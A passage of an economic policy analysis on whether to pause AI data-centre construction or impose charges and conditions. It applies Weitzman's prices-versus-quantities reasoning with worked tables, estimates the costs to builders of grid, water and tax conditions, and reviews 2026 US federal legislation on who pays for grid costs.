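The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a limit works better than a charge. Officials do not know exactly how much companies want to build, so they will set either one slightly wrong. If the charge is wrong, companies build too much or too little. That matters little if each extra gigawatt does about the same harm, but a great deal if the harm suddenly jumps.

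Suppose the first data centres in a region are worth either $12 billion or $8 billion per gigawatt to their builders, with equal odds, and that this value falls by $1 billion with each gigawatt built. Officials must choose a rule before they know the starting value. In one version, every gigawatt does $4 billion of harm. In the other, data centres do no harm until the grid is full at 6 GW, and each gigawatt beyond that causes $20 billion of blackout damage. The table gives the average loss compared with a rule that is right every time.

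| Rule | Steady harm of $4bn per GW | Grid full at 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Best single charge | 0 | $8bn |
| Limit of 6 GW | $2bn | 0 |
| Pause (limit of zero) | $20bn | $42bn |

Where the harm is steady, a $4 billion charge leads companies to build 8 GW if the projects are worth a lot and 4 GW if they are worth less, which is the right amount in both cases. On the grid that fills up, the best charge is $6 billion. Companies then build 6 GW if the projects are worth a lot, but only 2 GW if they are worth less, which wastes two-thirds of the room on the grid.

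When harm rises gradually instead of jumping, Weitzman's result gives the average advantage of a charge over a limit as

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

Here *b* is how fast the harm from an extra gigawatt rises, *c* is how fast the value of an extra gigawatt to builders falls, and *σ²* is the variance of the officials' error about that value. A charge is better when *b* is smaller than *c*. When each extra gigawatt does the same harm, *b* is 0, *c* is 1 and *σ²* is 4, which gives the $2 billion difference in the table.

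A charge suits carbon dioxide, since each tonne does about the same damage. For a remote part of the Texas grid or the reservoirs of Corpus Christi, a limit is more suitable. Officials can also combine the two by auctioning a fixed amount of capacity, much as Singapore made companies compete for 80 MW after its pause.

Poor information can justify a limit too. If a city does not know how close its wells are to running dry, it may be wise to approve only a little construction until it has measured them. A limit can also be easier to enforce than a charge. Texas could not have collected a charge per gallon from the companies that ignored its water survey, but an inspector can easily see whether a company is building a data centre.

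All these arguments support some limit. A pause sets the limit at zero, which is right only if even the best project would do more harm than good, or if officials cannot yet tell good projects from bad ones.

### What a pause can buy

A pause keeps companies from getting permits under weak rules while stricter ones are being written. Those permits can last for decades, and companies that expect stricter terms have a reason to get theirs first, as developers in Texas can do until the new governor takes office in January.

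A statewide pause can also help communities that are too small to bargain alone. A company can walk away from one town much more easily than from a whole state, so the state can ask for more. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues that a town's pause may push a project into a neighbouring area with weaker protections, while a state's pause gives regulators time to write rules for everyone. In its case for a federal pause, the institute cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis.

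Ohio is the best example of a pause that led to lasting rules. In 2023 AEP Ohio, a large utility that serves Columbus, stopped agreeing to connect new data centres. The pause lasted until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. That month, state regulators approved a large-load tariff, a separate rate and contract for very big users. A new data centre above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, presumably because many companies had never been sure they would build.

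But Ohio could probably have introduced the tariff without the pause. Virginia's regulators approved similar terms, including 14-year contracts, in November 2025, while the state continued to connect data centres.

#### The value of waiting

A town can benefit from waiting when a decision is hard to undo and it will know more later. Suppose a data centre has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well and bringing the town $100 million, which is about five years of tax from a 50 MW site at full rates. Otherwise, wells run dry or the company leaves early, and the data centre costs the town $100 million.

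The town could approve the project now, or spend a year on a study that shows whether the project is good and approve it only if it is. The delay reduces the gain by 5 per cent.

| Town's choice | If good | If bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | +$100m | −$100m | +$20m |
| Wait, and the developer stays | +$95m | 0 | +$57m |
| Wait, with a 50% chance that the developer leaves | +$47.5m | 0 | +$28.5m |
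| Approve now, with the developer paying for most damage | +$100m | −$20m | +$52m |

The study is worth $37 million to the town if the developer is certain to stay. Waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of losing the developer is above 65 per cent, so a town with real doubts about a project can reasonably take its time.

The result changes if the developer must put up money in advance to cover most of the damage. Approving now is then worth $52 million, and waiting is better only if the chance of losing the developer is below 9 per cent. The town has to hold the money or have a bank guarantee it, because a subsidiary that owns a single data centre can go bankrupt and leave nothing to claim.

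Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything, because the town would face the same gamble a year later and would have lost a little of the gain. Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause works only if officials use the time to gather data, make deals more open and work with the people affected. The Urban Institute offers a checklist for that work in Balu (2026), *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium*. But a town can ask the same questions about a single application without stopping the others.

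### What a pause costs besides time

A developer can budget for a known charge but not for a pause of unknown length. After one pause, developers and lenders have to allow for the possibility of another, so independent developers who rely on debt may have to pay more to borrow even after permitting resumes.

Temporary pauses can also become permanent. Outside two exempt areas, the Dutch government's nine-month halt on the largest sites never ended. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year pause on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, about the size of a small supermarket, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The institute lists Groton as a strong example, so supporters may not see a permanent ban as a failure. Other pauses, including Amsterdam's, have ended roughly on time. A fixed end date helps, but a legislature can extend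 the pause.

A pause also stops good projects along with bad ones. A statewide freeze in Texas would block a site near Houston, where the grid can cope, as well as one at Childress, where it cannot. The R Street Institute opposes New York's pause, arguing that it would reduce investment and set the US back in competition with China. The Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could leave the underlying problems unsolved.

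The Georgetown Climate Center, which works on state climate policy, is more neutral. Its *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* sorts moratoriums into three types by their goals and calls them all "a blunt policy instrument". It suggests that governments and companies could deal with many concerns beforehand by disclosing more, consulting residents, and cutting emissions and resource use.

Some opponents of a pause make a weaker argument. *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says the country can avoid price rises without a pause, partly because companies will build less than they have announced. That may be true, but it implies that slower building would hold prices down.

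The alternative to conditions may be a ban rather than free building. In a July poll cited in Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), 74 per cent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. The article opposes pauses on free-market grounds but accepts that residents are entitled to ask about noise, water, bills and tax breaks. If politicians leave those questions unanswered, voters may demand a ban.

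### What conditions would cost builders

The table gives rough costs for a one-gigawatt AI campus that costs $41 billion to build. The figures for lines, water and tax follow from estimates given earlier. The figure for the gas plant is based on a price of about $2.5 billion per gigawatt, which is very approximate while turbines are scarce.

| Condition | What the builder does | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
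| Large-load tariff | Pays for new lines and guarantees minimum payments | $0.8bn once |
| Duty to bring power | Builds or pays for a new power plant | $2.5bn once |
| Reduced use at peak hours | Cuts its draw from the grid when supply is tight | $30m–$60m a year |
| Water limit | Uses dry cooling or brings in a new source | About $35m a year |
| No sales-tax exemption | Pays 6 per cent on servers | $1.7bn once, and again on new chips |
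| No secrecy agreements | Names itself and discloses its power and water use | Close to nothing |

A large-load tariff charges a data centre for the equipment it needs and requires minimum payments even if the company leaves early or never arrives. These payments cost a serious developer very little, because data centres run day and night and would use most of the power anyway, but they are expensive for a company that has requested the same power in five places.

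Requiring data centres to bring new electricity supply addresses the larger part of the rise in household bills, which comes from tight wholesale markets rather than new power lines. Part of the cost is offset because a data centre with its own power plant buys less electricity. Ireland adopted a similar requirement only in December 2025, too recently to show results.

Cutting use at peak hours may be the cheapest way to make room for data centres. A grid needs enough plants for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year and has spare capacity the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 GW of new demand without new plants if those customers cut their yearly use by an average of 0.25 per cent. Based on the earlier estimates of chip rents, a one-gigawatt site would lose $30 million to $60 million a year in income,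 or less if batteries kept the computers running. At PJM's latest auction price, a gigawatt of capacity costs $119 million a year, so a site that avoided those payments by cutting its use would save money. The Duke estimate does not account for bottlenecks in local power lines, and some customers will not accept interruptions.

Ending sales-tax exemptions is the condition most likely to move projects elsewhere. A state that does so alone becomes more expensive than its neighbours, but if states agreed to act together, the change would mainly raise revenue. Ending secrecy agreements is the condition least likely to move projects. Developers use these agreements to stop landowners from raising prices and rivals from learning their plans, but a council that signs one cannot tell residents who will be using their water. Amazon and Google have started to drop them, according to Barkin and colleagues.

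The one-off costs in the table add up to $5 billion, or 12 per cent of the cost of the campus. Without the power plant, they come to 6 per cent. CCIA assumed that a 15.6 per cent rise in costs would stop or move about 20 per cent of construction. At that rate, the conditions would stop or move 8 per cent of construction without the duty to bring power, and 16 per cent with it. That would put 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of GDP at risk before offsets, compared with 1.3 per cent in the second year of a national pause on new starts. CCIA's assumption probably exaggerates how strongly companies respond, so the conditions may cost less than this.

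### The federal bills on who pays

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026. The bill would have told state regulators to consider making data centres cover the higher costs their power use causes. Congress could not have gone much further this way, because it cannot force states to follow federal standards when they set retail electricity rates (Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the states' existing move to large-load tariffs.

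Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the bill the next day. He argued that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

The GRID Act, which Senator Hawley introduced in February with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is much stricter. *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills* (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya, 2026) reports that the bill would make new data centres use power sources separate from the existing grid and give current ones ten years to switch. In mid-September its sponsors were still asking for a committee hearing. Both this bill and the Ratepayer Protection Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

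The GRID Act would protect households from rising prices, but a data centre that left the grid would stop contributing to the grid's fixed costs. The data centre's own power plant could not supply its neighbours in a heatwave, and it would need spare turbines in case one failed. At $2.5 billion per gigawatt, replacing the supply of all 57 GW of existing data centres would cost about $140 billion, much of it spent duplicating plants that already work.

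#### The law Congress passed

Heinrich was also one of four senators negotiating a larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The president signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026), 11 weeks after Heinrich had blocked the weaker bill. Its main purpose is to speed up permits for energy projects, and the fight over it deeply divided Democrats (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026).

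The law covers AI data centres, facilities that run software services, and cryptocurrency mines. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), operators must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. Before a utility builds or upgrades equipment for a site, it must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the operator. Operators may still owe those costs after ending their contracts, so households should no longer have to pay for lines to data centres that never open.

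Charging data centres more for transmission would be a modest expense for the industry. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centres could pay $55 billion towards transmission, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Even if the extra $35 billion all fell due in one year, it would equal only 3 per cent of companies' projected average annual spending on US data centres. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work.

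Households would benefit slowly. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) projects that household electricity bills would be $50 to $78 a year lower in 2040 under the version of the bill introduced in September than without it. Some of that saving would come from easier permits for cheap power plants rather than from charging data centres.

One gap that could matter a lot is wholesale prices. A data centre that pays for every line it needs can still push up the price of capacity in PJM, and it is not clear how a rule about assigned costs would affect a price set by auction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that developers must now also "develop power to supply" a new site, in an interview reported by ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). That requirement would address the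 problem, but news accounts of the law's terms describe only duties to pay.

The other gap concerns retail rates. EconoTimes describes a flat ban on passing data centres' extra retail costs to other customers, but Goggin and colleagues, writing about the September version, say states could adopt the further protections. States set retail rates, so the protection may depend on their cooperation.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules on sharing the costs. Final rules will take longer. McCarthy (2026) says in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question is how the commission will prioritise all the new work the law gives it.

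A pause until FERC finishes would gain little if the law works as intended. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped negotiate it, said it applies to current and future data centres. If it does, a company could not escape the charges by getting its permits early. The law does much less about noise, local water and air pollution from gas turbines, so states and towns still have to write their own rules on those.

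### Whether builders accept the terms

When computing is scarce, companies have good reason to accept most conditions. A year's delay postpones $11 billion to $23 billion of rental income per gigawatt, while paying for the power lines costs less than $1 billion. A developer who waits can buy better chips, which offsets some of the cost of the delay, but the delay still costs more than the lines.

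Barkin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their database of projects. They are less worried about candidates who want only conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling or negotiate with the community and then build. Before the election, they estimated that 30 GW would be exposed if the candidates who favoured a pause won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive ones did. These estimates assume that conditions would stop almost nothing, which is the judgement of experienced analysts and not a measurement.

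Companies' behaviour mostly suggests that they will accept charges and conditions. Technology executives pledged at the White House in March to pay more of the energy costs of their data centres, and nearly all the large users in Texas answered the governor's audit. In Australia, the operator AirTrunk has offered A$37 million to the community around a proposed A$3.7 billion site, or 1 per cent of the cost. But Diode gave up its project near Dallas after deciding that it did not meet the governor's terms. Small developers with thin margins will probably drop out more often than Amazon or Google, which would give the largest companies a greater share of the industry.

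A condition can still amount to a ban, depending on its wording. If a data centre must pay for its own power lines, the company can weigh the cost and decide whether to pay it. But if a project must not raise anyone's bill by any amount, as Senator Warnock proposed for Georgia, the developer may be unable to prove in advance that it will comply. A developer who can't prove this has to wait as long as under a pause.
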